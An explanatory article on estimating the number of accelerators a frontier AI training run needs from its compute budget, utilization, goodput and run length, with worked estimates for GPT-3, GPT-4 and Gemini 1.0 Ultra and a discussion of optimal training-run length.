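# How to size a frontier AI training cluster from its compute budget and run length

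## The equation that links compute, chips, utilization and time

Developers train large AI models on clusters of thousands of specialised chips, connected by a fast network so that they can all work on one model at once. Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues estimated in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) that one NVIDIA V100, a common data-centre chip of the time, would need about 288 years to train OpenAI's language model GPT-3. A cluster does the same work in weeks. The size of the cluster depends mainly on how much arithmetic the model requires and how soon the developer wants it finished.

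The calculation is simple enough to do by hand. Developers use it to plan training runs, and outside analysts work backwards with it to estimate undisclosed figures for models whose makers publish little. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model may pose systemic risks once its training has taken more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give providers a version of the calculation for checking whether their models exceed that threshold.

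The unit of arithmetic is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication. Rates are in FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second. Many papers write "FLOPs" for the count and "FLOPS" for the rate, so it helps to check whether a figure is a count or a rate. The numbers are so large that people in the field write 1e26 for a 1 with 26 zeros after it. A teraFLOP/s is 1e12 FLOP/s, and a petaFLOP/s is 1e15.

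Six quantities enter the calculation.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| C | Training compute | The total FLOP that the training run requires |
| n | Number of accelerators | The chips built for AI arithmetic, such as NVIDIA's GPUs or Google's TPUs, that work on the run |
| P | Peak rate | The maximum FLOP/s of one accelerator in a stated number format |
| u | Model FLOP utilization (MFU) | The share of the peak rate that goes into operations the model mathematically needs, while training is running |
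| g | Goodput | The share of elapsed time that goes into training progress the developer keeps |
| T | Run length | The calendar time from start to end, in seconds |

An accelerator that never fell below its peak would perform P × T operations over the run. Real accelerators spend part of each second waiting for data or doing extra work, which u takes into account, and on some days the whole job stands still, which g takes into account. Multiplying by the number of accelerators gives the total:

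C = n × P × u × g × T

Solving for the number of accelerators gives the form that a planner needs:

n = C / (P × u × g × T)

The European Commission writes the same relation with four factors: number of chips, duration, peak rate and average utilization. It averages utilization over the whole duration, so that figure already includes the lost time that g covers separately. Keeping u and g separate makes planning easier because u, how busy the chips are while training runs, depends mostly on software and network design, while g depends on breakdowns and restarts.

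### Counting the operations

For a language model, C follows from the size of the model and the amount of training text. The model consists mostly of large matrices of numbers called parameters, which training adjusts. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To process a token, the model multiplies a list of numbers representing it by one matrix after another. Each parameter requires one multiplication and one addition to a running sum, so this forward pass takes about two operations per parameter per token.

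Training adds a backward pass. The model has predicted the next token, and the training software compares the prediction with the real one and works back through the layers to find how each parameter should change. At every matrix this takes two multiplications of the same size as the original. One gives the effect on the error of the matrix's inputs, which the layer before it needs, and the other gives the effect of the parameters themselves. That makes four more operations per parameter, and six in all:

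C ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) sets out this count. Readers can check it layer by layer using the appendix by Narayanan and colleagues. A standard layer has about 12h² parameters, where h is the layer's width, the number of values that represent each token. For each token, the forward pass through the layer takes 6h² operations to prepare the inputs of the attention step, 2h² to combine the results and 16h² in the feed-forward part. The total is 24h², twice the number of parameters.

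GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so the rule gives 3.15e23 FLOP. A model with 500 billion parameters would reach 1e26 FLOP after about 33 trillion tokens. A sparse model uses only some of its parameters for each token, and only these active parameters count. Generating a token, for example during an attempt at a task in reinforcement learning, requires no backward pass, so it takes two operations per active parameter instead of six.

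C and P must count operations the same way. Some authors count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the method notes for its database of AI models, counts them as two, because chip makers do so when they state peak rates. If C counts the pair as one operation and P counts it as two, the equation gives half the number of chips needed.

The rule's main omission is attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the other tokens in its context. These comparisons multiply token representations with each other without using parameters, so a parameter count doesn't include them. The compute they take per token grows in proportion to the context length, so the compute for a whole sequence grows with the square of its length. In the formula of Narayanan and colleagues, attention adds a fraction equal to the context length divided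 by six times the model's width, or 2.8% for GPT-3, which had a context of 2,048 tokens and a width of 12,288. Kaplan and colleagues get half that fraction. Leaving out comparisons with later tokens, which a language model ignores anyway, would explain the difference. Kaplan and colleagues dropped the term because their models' widths far exceeded one twelfth of the context length.

The European Commission misstates this condition in a footnote, where it compares the context length with the number of parameters instead of the model's width. By that version, a model with one billion parameters would meet the condition at any context well below 12 billion tokens.

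Omitting attention matters for narrower models with longer contexts. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) reports that a model with eight billion parameters and sequences of 8,192 tokens uses 45.0 billion operations per token for the parameters and another 12.9 billion for attention, or 22% of the total. Large models are wider, so attention makes up a smaller share of their operations. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, found that the simple rule fell only about 6% short of a detailed count for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

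The lengths of the training documents matter too, since many developers let tokens attend only to other tokens in the same document. With such a mask, attention made up about 2% of the operations in the pre-training (the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text) described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). But the average can mislead, because a few long sequences can take most of the compute even when short ones supply most of the tokens. *NSP* (2026), a paper on training with sequences of very different lengths, shows such a batch. An outsider who knows only the total number of tokens cannot correct for this.

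Parameter counts vary depending on whether they include the input embedding and the output layer. The input embedding, a table that turns each token into a list of numbers, only requires a lookup, so its parameters add almost no compute. The output layer, which turns the final result into a score for every word in the vocabulary, is a matrix multiplication. Kaplan and colleagues left out both. According to *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), ignoring the output layer understates compute by roughly 10% for the larger models in that study and by roughly 90% for the smallest. The error is negligible at frontier scale. With a vocabulary of 51,200 tokens, GPT-3's output layer would hold about 0.4% of its parameters.

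### Peak rates and the sparsity trap

An accelerator's peak rate, in operations per second, is higher when it uses fewer bits for each number, but the arithmetic is less precise. BF16, a 16-bit format, is the usual reference for large training runs. Under the Commission's guidance, every operation counts equally whatever its format, so switching to 8-bit arithmetic raises the peak rate P without changing the compute C.

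For ordinary training, P should be the dense rate, which is 989 teraFLOP/s in BF16 for NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre GPU. NVIDIA's data sheet lists 1,979 teraFLOP/s, with an asterisk. Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100*, a page for users of a university cluster, explains that the asterisk means "with sparsity" and that the values without it are half. Sparsity is a hardware feature that skips part of the work when half the numbers in each small block of a matrix are zero. Ordinary training uses full matrices, so it gains nothing from this feature.

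NVIDIA's table does list 989, but for a different format, TF32, and again as the sparse rate. The number 1,979 is also the correct dense rate for the 8-bit format FP8. A figure is therefore of little use without both its format and the word "dense" or "sparse".

For its newer products, NVIDIA often quotes rates for a whole rack. It gives 360 petaFLOP/s in 16-bit formats for the GB200 NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs, and 10 petaFLOP/s for the "superchip" inside it, which has two GPUs. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* divides the rack figure by 72 and then by two to remove sparsity, which leaves 2.5 petaFLOP/s per GPU. A reader who mistook the superchip for one GPU and overlooked the sparsity would overstate the rate per GPU by a factor of four. NVIDIA notes below its table for the successor rack, the GB300 NVL72, that the figures assume sparsity unless otherwise stated.

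### Utilization, in two versions

No cluster reaches its peak computing speed, because chips wait for data from memory or other chips and some steps cannot start until others finish. In 2022, Aakanksha Chowdhery and colleagues at Google introduced model FLOP utilization in their paper on the language model PaLM. It measures the share of a cluster's peak speed that goes into the calculations needed to train the model.

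*Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) restates the PaLM definition of MFU as a ratio of speeds. It is the number of tokens the cluster processes per second, divided by the number it would process if every chip ran at peak and did only the operations the model requires. That maximum is the cluster's peak rate divided by the operations per token, which equal six times the number of parameters plus the attention term. NVIDIA's A100, the predecessor of the H100, has a dense 16-bit peak of 312 teraFLOP/s. GPT-3 needs about 1.05 trillion operations per token, so an A100 could process at most just under 300 tokens per second. If it processes 100, MFU is about 34%.

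Calculating MFU this way requires no measurements from inside the chip. The peak comes from a data sheet, the operations per token from the model's design, and the speed from timing the run. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) distinguishes MFU from the "GPU utilization" that monitoring software displays, which can stay high while MFU drops because the chips are waiting for memory. A dashboard reading, even one of 95%, is therefore not a sound basis for sizing a cluster.

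Hardware utilization is easy to confuse with MFU, but it counts every operation the chips perform, including repeated ones. The backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, called activations, and a large model's activations do not fit in the chips' memory, so developers often discard most of them and recompute them for the backward pass. Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, found that full recomputation lengthened training by 30–40%. They proposed recomputing only the activations that take up a lot of memory but need little arithmetic to produce.

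Their measurements on a 530-billion-parameter model and 2,240 A100s show how far MFU and hardware utilization can diverge. MFU was 42.1% with full recomputation and 54.2% with the new method. Full recomputation repeats the forward pass, which adds a third to the operations and brings hardware utilization to about 56%. The new method recomputes little, so its hardware utilization was about 55%. The chips were therefore about equally busy in both cases, but the new method trained 29% faster. MFU reflects that gain because it excludes repeated operations, and it belongs in the sizing equation because C excludes them too.

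Erben and colleagues put typical MFU at 20–60% for language models, and Epoch AI puts it at 30–50% for large distributed runs. Newer chips do not guarantee higher MFU. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, from November 2026, reports 21% for steady-state pre-training, measured against the dense BF16 peak of NVIDIA's B300.

This spread is the main weakness of estimates that start from hardware. In one worked example, the European Commission assumes 50% utilization for a model that used 370,000 H100-hours and arrives at 6.5e23 FLOP. At 30% utilization the answer would be 3.9e23, or 40% lower, although the guidelines ask providers for estimates accurate to within 30%. For this reason, Epoch AI prefers to count operations from parameters and tokens wherever those are public. Erben and colleagues still recommend the hardware method to regulators, because developers guard their architectures and datasets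 more closely than their chip-hours, and a cloud company can confirm how many chips a customer used. For 23 models with enough published detail to apply both methods, they report that the two estimates typically differ by a factor of 1.4, which is tolerable for a legal threshold but large for someone ordering chips.

### Goodput

MFU measures efficiency only while a run is training, and goodput accounts for the time lost. The Next Web's *AI training efficiency* defines infrastructure-level goodput as the fraction of time a job is in a healthy training state and not down because of faults or scheduling delays. The g in the sizing equation is a little stricter because it also excludes training that has to be redone. Developers save a copy of the model at intervals, and when a chip or cable fails, the job goes back to the last copy and repeats the training done since then. At 90% goodput, a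 90-day run contains 81 days of lasting progress.

Whether a loss counts in u or g depends on how a developer measures them. In the Beam run, MFU was 21% in steady state and 18% when the average included the slow steps after each restart. A planner can use 21% for u and reduce g to account for the slow steps, or use 18% and leave them out of g. Using 18% and also reducing g for those steps would count the same loss twice.

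### The 2021 estimate for GPT-3

Narayanan and colleagues published an early worked version of the equation. They were extending Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's software for splitting a model across many GPUs, and wanted to show that it brought training times down to something practical. Their formula was

time ≈ 8 × tokens × parameters / (n × X)

where X is the rate that each GPU actually achieves. For GPT-3 they used 300 billion tokens, 175 billion parameters, 1,024 A100s and a measured 140 teraFLOP/s per GPU. The numerator comes to 4.2e23 operations, and the cluster performs 1.43e17 per second. Dividing the two gives 2.93 million seconds, or 34 days. For a model of one trillion parameters and 450 billion tokens, on 3,072 A100s at 163 teraFLOP/s, the result was 84 days.

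The factor is 8 rather than 6 because their software recomputed the activations. The forward pass takes two operations per parameter, repeating it takes another two, and the backward pass takes four. The formula still gives the right time because the rate of 140 teraFLOP/s also includes the repeated operations. But 140 out of 312 teraFLOP/s, or 45%, is hardware utilization. Only six of every eight operations were necessary for the model, so MFU was about 34%, which corresponds to the 100 tokens per second in the earlier example.

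Mixing the two conventions gives a wrong estimate. With the factor 6 and a utilization of 34%, the estimate is again 34 days. With the factor 6 and the published 45%, it falls to 25 days, and a planner with a fixed deadline would order a quarter too few chips. This mistake is easy to make because older papers often give a percentage of peak without mentioning recomputation.

Recomputation cut throughput by up to a third when the GPUs processed small batches, but it also freed memory for larger batches. With those, the system reached up to twice the best throughput it achieved without recomputation.

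The 34-day figure is a projection from measured speed, and the formula doesn't account for lost time. At a goodput of 90%, the run would take about 38 days.

### A run of 1e26 FLOP on H100s

Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 1e26 FLOP in 90 days on H100s, which have a dense BF16 peak of 989 teraFLOP/s. Suppose also that MFU is 40%, in the middle of Epoch AI's range, and goodput is 90%. Each H100 then performs 989e12 × 0.4 × 0.9, or about 356 trillion, useful operations per second, averaged over calendar time. That is 3.08e19 operations per day (86,400 seconds), so the run needs 3.25 million chip-days, or about 36,000 H100s for 90 days.

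The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they are.

| Input changed | H100s needed |
|---|---|
| None | 36,100 |
| Compute of 2e26 FLOP | 72,200 |
| Sparse peak (1,979 teraFLOP/s) used by mistake | 18,100 |
| MFU of 30% | 48,200 |
| MFU of 50% | 28,900 |
| Goodput of 80% | 40,600 |
| Goodput of 100% | 32,500 |
| Run length of 45 days | 72,200 |
| Run length of 180 days | 18,100 |

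The equation is a chain of multiplications, so an error of a given percentage has the same effect in any term, but errors tend to be larger in some terms than in others. Varying MFU across the 20–60% range of Erben and colleagues changes the answer from 72,200 chips to 24,100. Goodput can change the count less, since even a run without failures would save only a tenth of the chips. The sparse peak is the most dangerous entry in the table, because 18,100 chips looks plausible but a cluster of that size would need 180 days for the job.

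Halving the run length doubles the number of chips needed only if u and g stay the same on the larger cluster. Narayanan and colleagues tested how training speed scales with GPT-3's architecture by raising the number of GPUs from 384 to 1,536. They kept the global batch, the amount of text the whole cluster processes between two updates of the model, at 1,536 sequences. With their method, the estimated training time fell from 84 days to 23, so four times as many GPUs made the run about 3.7 times as fast, close to the ideal fourfold speedup.

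They ran the same test on ZeRO-3, a rival method that spreads the parameters over all GPUs, which have to fetch them from each other during training. The estimated training time fell from 90 days on 384 GPUs to 74 on 768, but stayed at 74 on 1,536. The last doubling did not shorten the run because the rate per GPU halved, from 88 to 44 teraFLOP/s. The comparison comes from the developers of the competing software, who ran ZeRO-3 without a technique that might have helped it. Still, it shows that n and u are not independent. With more GPUs, each had a smaller share of the same batch to work on and could no longer hide the communication time behind computation.

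Korthikanti and colleagues avoided this by enlarging the batch along with the cluster. When they increased the cluster from 280 GPUs to 2,240 and the batch size eightfold, MFU fell only from 56.0% to 54.2%. But a developer cannot enlarge the batch forever, because beyond some point extra text per update improves the model little. Failures also become more frequent as the number of parts rises, which lowers g. If the 45-day version of the example run reached an MFU of 35% and a goodput of 85%, it would need about 87,400 H100s, or 2.4 times as many as the 90-day run.

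## GPT-4 in 2022: estimating a run whose size was never published

OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 and released it in March 2023 without publishing any term in the sizing equation. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company declined to disclose the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method, citing competition and the safety implications of large models. Outsiders therefore have to estimate the run's size from whatever they can learn about the chips, the run length and the utilization.

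The technical report gives compute only as ratios. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss, a measure of its error in predicting text, from small models trained in the same way with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute. It fitted a curve of the form L(C) = aC^b + c to the small models' losses and extended it to GPT-4. The published charts show compute relative to GPT-4's, which is set to 1. A FLOP count for any one of the small models would be enough to calculate GPT-4's, but OpenAI published none.

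### Where the circulating figures come from

The best-known figures come from SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm. In its July article *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, Patel and Wong (2023) wrote that they had gathered information on the model "from many sources". The training figures were behind a paywall, and most people know them from copies. One copy, *GPT-4 Tokens*, gives about 2.15e25 FLOP on about 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days, at about 32% to 36% MFU.

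With the A100's peak of 312 teraFLOP/s and the middle of each range, the calculation is

25,000 × 312e12 × 0.34 × 95 days × 86,400 seconds ≈ 2.2e25 FLOP

The low ends of both ranges give 1.9e25 FLOP, and the high ends give 2.4e25. An analyst who knew only the chips and the run length would have had to assume a utilization, and Epoch AI's usual 30–50% would have given an estimate between 1.9e25 and 3.2e25.

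This calculation leaves out goodput because the 34% utilization already covers both u and g. *GPT-4 Tokens* attributes the low utilization partly to "an absurd number of failures" and the restarts that followed. If goodput was 90%, the cluster's MFU while training was running would have been about 38%, and if goodput was 80%, about 43%. Multiplying the 34% by a goodput of 90% would count the failures twice and lower the estimate to 2.0e25 FLOP. A planner who made the same mistake when sizing a cluster for 2.15e25 FLOP in 95 days would order about 2,700 A100s too many.

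Someone probably calculated the reported utilization from the compute, chip count and run length, rather than reading it off OpenAI's monitoring. At their full peak rate, 25,000 A100s would perform 6.1e25 operations in 90 days and 6.7e25 in 100. Dividing 2.15e25 by these totals gives 35% and 32%, almost exactly the reported MFU range. If so, the multiplication above only undoes an earlier division, and its agreement with 2.15e25 is no evidence that the number is right. The range of 1.9e25 to 2.4e25 would also be meaningless, because the higher utilization belongs with the shorter run, and pairing them that way gives 2.2e25 at both ends.

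### The count from parameters and tokens

If the utilization came from the compute, the compute must have come from somewhere else, and the likeliest place is the rule of six operations per parameter per token. The SemiAnalysis figures describe GPT-4 as a sparse model with 16 "experts", alternative blocks of about 111 billion parameters each. Every token passes through two of them and through about 55 billion parameters that all tokens share. That makes roughly 1.8 trillion parameters in total but only 277 billion active ones, which the copies round to 280 billion. With 13 trillion training tokens, the rule gives

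6 × 280e9 × 13e12 ≈ 2.2e25 FLOP

The 13 trillion tokens include repeats, since OpenAI reportedly trained on its text twice and its code four times. This total is the right number for a compute estimate because the second pass over a document takes as many operations as the first.

Here the two methods agree to within about 2%. Erben and colleagues found a typical gap of a factor of 1.4, so the close match probably reflects a shared source rather than accuracy. With the rule's unrounded product, 2.18e25 FLOP, the implied utilization is 36.0% for a 90-day run and 32.4% for a 100-day run, which fits the reported range even better than before.

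The cross-check still suggests that the model was sparse, unless several of the other figures are badly wrong. A dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, would have needed 1.4e26 FLOP to train on the same text with 1.8 trillion parameters. That is more than twice what 25,000 A100s could do in 95 days at constant peak throughput. Some copies of the figures also list 560 teraFLOP for generating one token, which is a thousand times too high. Two operations for each of 280 billion active parameters come to 560 billion operations, or 560 gigaFLOP.

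NVIDIA, which made the chips, later provided some support for this estimate. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, put GPT-4 at about 1.8 trillion parameters and "several trillion tokens", and said that training it on a single GPU would take a thousand years (AIwire, 2024). If he meant an H100, a thousand years would be 3.1e25 FLOP at peak and 1.2e25 at 40% utilization, which is roughly consistent with 2.15e25. But Huang was speaking eight months after the SemiAnalysis article, and he may have been repeating a number already well known in the industry. He also gave the total parameter count, while the compute depends on the active count.

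### Testing other chip counts

Online discussions often give a different chip count, 10,000 A100s. SemiAnalysis later put the cluster at about 20,000 A100s in *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024), while keeping the 2.15e25 FLOP and the 90 to 100 days. With the compute fixed at 2.15e25 FLOP, the equation shows what each count would imply.

| A100s | Run length at 34% utilization | Run length at 50% utilization | Utilization needed for 95 days |
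|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 235 days | 160 days | 84% |
| 20,000 | 117 days | 80 days | 42% |
| 25,000 | 94 days | 64 days | 34% |

If the compute and run length are right, the count of 10,000 A100s must be too low. Those GPUs would have had to average 84% utilization over three months, including time lost to failures, whereas Korthikanti and colleagues reached 54% on 2,240 A100s in a short benchmark. The count would be possible if the run had lasted five to eight months or the model had been much smaller. At 34% utilization, 10,000 A100s would have performed 8.7e24 operations in 95 days, which is below the EU's 10^25 threshold.

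Choosing between 20,000 and 25,000 chips is harder. With 20,000, utilization is 40–44%, which is ordinary for a large run, and there is much less reason to think failures crippled the cluster. With 25,000, it is 32–36%, which is low enough to need an explanation. Both counts could be right if OpenAI had 25,000 A100s but many of them were usually broken or held in reserve. Patel and Nishball describe such idle machines as normal in large clusters, though applying this to GPT-4 is a guess. If the original 34% was a real measurement and the cluster had 20,000 chips, the compute estimate would drop to 1.7e25 FLOP.

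A planner would draw different conclusions from the two counts about how many chips a run of this size requires, even though the total compute barely changes. The total of 2.15e25 doesn't determine which count to use.

### How uncertain the estimate is

Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at 2.1e25 FLOP, working from the training hardware and duration, and calls the estimate "Low-precision" in its list of models above 10^25 FLOP. In its method notes, Epoch AI sorts estimates into three categories of confidence, each with a 90% interval:

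| Category | 90% interval | The same interval around 2.1e25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | within a factor of 3 | 7e24 to 6.3e25 |
| Likely | within a factor of 10 | 2.1e24 to 2.1e26 |
| Speculative | within a factor of about 31 | 6.8e23 to 6.5e26 |

An estimate is "Confident" if the developer reported the details, or if the only missing detail is one that varies within known limits, such as utilization. It is "Likely" if more details are missing. It is "Speculative" if it relies almost entirely on plausible ranges for unreported quantities. The method notes use GPT-4 as their example of a speculative estimate, because its run length and hardware come from secondhand reporting.

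Read literally, the last row would allow GPT-4 to have used only twice the compute of GPT-3, or more than the 4.6e26 FLOP that Epoch AI gives for xAI's Grok-3, the highest figure in its list. Few people would take either possibility seriously. The category is coarse and applies to the least certain of three entries (compute, parameters and dataset size), so it may overstate the doubt about compute alone.

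The spread of 1.9e25 to 2.4e25 FLOP is too narrow because it accounts for rounding in one set of figures but not for the chance that the figures themselves are wrong. A more useful range is 1.0e25 to 4.0e25 FLOP, which allows for either 20,000 or 25,000 chips, a run of 90 to 100 days, and Erben and colleagues' utilization range of 20–60% in place of the reported value. This range still assumes that the reported chip type and run length are correct.

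For GPT-4.5, a later OpenAI model, Epoch AI did state ranges of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s and 90 to 165 days. The high ends give 4.6 times as many GPU-days as the low ends, before accounting for utilization.

The GPT-4 estimate looks firmer than it is because it has been repeated. Tamay (2022) asked forecasters on Metaculus *How many FLOPS will be used to train GPT-4*, and their combined forecast was 1.3e25. The question resolved at 2.1e25 in October 2023, although OpenAI had published nothing that could confirm that figure. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) still used the 90 to 100 day run length to express a modern data center's capacity in GPT-4-sized runs.

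Cost estimates for GPT-4 also depend on the unpublished cluster size. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, estimated that the hardware cost $800 million to buy, and that the final run used up $40 million of hardware value and energy. The purchase price is the number of chips times a price per chip, so a cluster a fifth smaller than they assumed would have cost $640 million. They also assumed that experiments, failed attempts and fine-tuning bring the compute for developing a model to between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final run. A cluster sized for the final run alone has capacity for this other work only before or after that run.

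Inflection, another AI developer, said it trained Inflection-2.5 with 40% of GPT-4's compute. Epoch AI's own GPT-4 estimate would put that at 8.4e24 FLOP, but Inflection had already reported 1.0e25 for the weaker Inflection-2, so Epoch entered 1.0e25 for the newer model too. If 1.0e25 was 40% of GPT-4's compute, GPT-4 took 2.5e25 FLOP. That is well within the wider range, but Inflection presumably also relied on someone's estimate of GPT-4's compute.

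### Gemini 1.0 Ultra and the evidence from benchmarks

Google disclosed almost as little about Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the competitor to GPT-4 that it announced in December 2023. It named the chip but not how many it used. Data Center Dynamics quotes Google's technical report as saying that the training used "a large fleet of TPUv4 accelerators". Outside reports have put the fleet at between about 57,000 and 77,000 chips. A TPUv4 has a 16-bit peak of 275 teraFLOP/s, so at 40% utilization a fleet of that size would perform between 1.6e25 and 2.2e25 operations a month. The total is hard to estimate without a run length, since three months on the smaller fleet would give 4.9e25 operations and six months on the larger one 1.3e26.

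Epoch AI therefore combined the hardware details with the model's benchmark scores to estimate its training compute at 5.0e25 FLOP. For each benchmark, Epoch uses models whose training compute is known to fit an S-shaped curve of score against compute, then reads off the compute that corresponds to the score of the model being estimated. When there are several benchmarks, it takes the median of the results.

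To test the method, Epoch removed models with known compute from the data one at a time and estimated each from the rest. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. The method gave 2.6e25 FLOP for Llama 3 405B, when the true figure was 3.8e25, and 4.6e24 for DeepSeek-V2, when the true figure was 1.0e24.

The main source of error is that developers keep finding ways to get better scores from the same compute. A curve fitted to recent models will therefore underestimate an older model's training compute and overestimate a newer one's. For its 2024 estimates, Epoch used only models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It does not apply the method to reasoning models, which do extra computation when answering and so can score higher than their training compute would suggest.

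Benchmarks are a poor substitute for a chip count and a run length, because their average error, a factor of 2.2, is worse than the error from guessing utilization. But they provide an independent check, since a false rumour about the size of a cluster doesn't affect a model's test scores. The GPT-4 estimate lacks such a check, even though its inputs look more precise. Epoch's figures put Gemini Ultra at 2.4 times the compute of GPT-4. Gemini Ultra probably did take more, but the errors in both estimates are large enough that the ratio could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

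### The same run on H100s

Restating GPT-4 in H100s makes it easier to compare with later clusters. At the same utilization and run length, the number of chips changes only with the peak rate, so 25,000 A100s correspond to

25,000 × 312 / 989 ≈ 7,900 H100s

for 95 days. NVIDIA has used a very similar example. DailyAI's *NVIDIA Blackwell by the numbers* (2024) reports the company's statement that a model with 1.8 trillion parameters would have required 8,000 GPUs of the Hopper generation, to which the H100 belongs. At 34% utilization, 8,000 H100s would complete 2.15e25 FLOP in about three months.

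Newer software might reduce the number of H100s needed. Patel and Nishball report that developers achieve 40% MFU in 16-bit arithmetic when they train trillion-parameter models on H100s. If the whole run averaged 40%, about 6,600 H100s would be enough. If failures also took up a tenth of the time, the run would need about 7,400. Any of these clusters is less than a quarter the size of the 36,000-chip cluster that the 1e26 FLOP example required for a run of about the same length.

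## The 2022 argument that very long runs waste compute, and its later revisions

The sizing equation lets a developer use fewer chips by training for longer. The example run of 1e26 FLOP needs about 36,000 H100s if it lasts 90 days, but only about 2,500 if it lasts three and a half years. The smaller cluster would cost much less to buy, but developers of large models don't train this way. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) argues that this is because a rival who started later, with better chips and algorithms, would have a stronger model for the same money by the time such a run finished.

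### Why the best length is 1/r

A developer with a fixed sum to spend on chips and a deadline for finishing a model must decide when to start training. If the developer buys the chips on the day the run starts and uses them until the deadline, starting later leaves less time to train but provides more computing power for the same money.

Suppose the computing power a dollar buys grows at a steady continuous rate r per year. If it grows by a factor of k each year, then r = ln k, so doubling every year means r = 0.69 and tripling means r = 1.10. (Sevilla and colleagues call this rate g, but g stands for goodput in the sizing equation.)

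A run of T years has to start T years before the deadline, when a dollar buys only exp(−r × T) times as much computing power as it will at the deadline. The compute that the developer gets out of the budget is therefore proportional to

T × exp(−r × T)

The derivative with respect to T is (1 − r × T) × exp(−r × T). It is positive for short runs, negative for long ones, and zero at

T = 1/r

which is the best length. Beyond that point, starting a day earlier costs more in chip quality than it gains in training time. Neither the size of the budget nor the date of the deadline affects the result. For chips alone, Sevilla and colleagues used an estimate that performance per dollar doubles every 2.46 years. That makes r = ln 2 / 2.46 = 0.28, and the best run lasts about 3.6 years.

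Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, astronomers at the University of Arizona, had made much the same argument about scientific computing, half in jest, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (1999). They assumed that computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months and asked when to start a calculation of fixed size. If the job would take N months on today's machine and the researchers first wait s months, it finishes after s + N × 2^(−s/18) months. For long jobs, this total is shortest if they wait until the calculation itself will take 18 / ln 2, or about 26, months, which is again 1/r. Jobs that would take less than 26 months today finish soonest if they start immediately. A job that would now take 41.2 months finishes 3.25 months sooner if the researchers wait a year before buying a computer.

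### The scenarios and their corrections

Waiting can also bring better algorithms and a bigger budget. Sevilla and colleagues took their rate for algorithms from a 2020 measurement by Hernandez and Brown, who found that the compute needed to reach a given score in image recognition had fallen 44-fold in seven years, or ln 44 / 7 = 0.54 a year. For budgets, they used their own finding that the compute used in large training runs doubled every 6.3 months, a rate of 1.31. Better chips explained 0.28 of this, which left 1.03 for growth in spending. The effects of better chips, better algorithms and higher spending multiply, so their rates add.

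| What improves with waiting | Rate r per year | Best run length |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 0.28 | 3.6 years |
| Chips and algorithms | 0.82 | 1.2 years |
| Chips and budgets | 1.31 | 9.1 months |
| Chips, algorithms and budgets | 1.85 | 6.5 months |

The last row originally said about 2.5 months, because the calculation used a budget rate of 3.84 instead of 1.03. A correction in June 2023 replaced this with a figure more than twice as long. The row above it had already been corrected in September 2022. The surrounding text still reflects the error. The summary puts the best length at less than three months for developers who cannot upgrade their hardware during a run, and the conclusion gives a range that starts at 2.5 months. The wrong number made the model seem to explain what developers do, because 2.5 to 3 months is close to the length of real runs such as GPT-4's reported 90 to 100 days.

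The rows with budgets assume that a developer must start next year to spend next year's money. In practice, a developer can save the state of the model, add chips and continue, so there is no reason to delay the start until more money arrives. When Sevilla and colleagues worked this out for chips and budgets, the budget growth rate cancelled out and the best length went back to 3.6 years.

Algorithms are harder to replace halfway through. In May 2026 the authors added a case, developed by Sebastian DeLorenzo, in which new chips join the run as money comes in but all of them use the algorithm chosen on the first day. Writing r_h, r_a and r_b for the rates of hardware, algorithms and budgets, the best length T satisfies

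(1 + r_a / (r_b + r_h)) × r_h × T + r_a × r_b / (r_b + r_h)² × (exp((r_b + r_h) × T) − 1) = 1

This equation has no algebraic solution, but candidate values of T are easy to check. With the 2022 rates and T = 0.85 years, the first term is 0.34 and the second is 0.66, which sum to 1, so the best length is about 10.2 months. The simpler results are special cases, since the condition reduces to r_h × T = 1 without algorithmic progress and to (r_h + r_a) × T = 1 without budget growth.

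The 10.2-month figure is shorter than the 1.2 years for chips and algorithms on a fixed budget, even though adding chips mid-run was supposed to remove the effect of budgets. This is because chips bought late in the run must also use the old algorithm. The faster the budget grows, the larger the share of total compute these late chips supply, and the more the developer gains by starting later with a better algorithm.

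### The 2025 update

The model's results depend on its assumed rates of progress, and the rate for algorithms came from image recognition. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* (2023), a critique from a mentorship programme between Epoch AI and Harvard students, made an interim recalculation using Epoch AI's newer estimate of algorithmic progress, equivalent to about 2.5x a year. The result was 10.0 months when counting improvements in chips and algorithms, and 5.4 months when also counting growth in budgets.

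In 2025, Epoch AI replaced both rates. It took 3x a year for algorithms, with a confidence interval of 2x to 6x, and 1.35x for chip performance per dollar, with an interval of 1.25x to 1.47x. The best length in months is then

12 / (ln 3 + ln 1.35) = 12 / (1.10 + 0.30) ≈ 8.6

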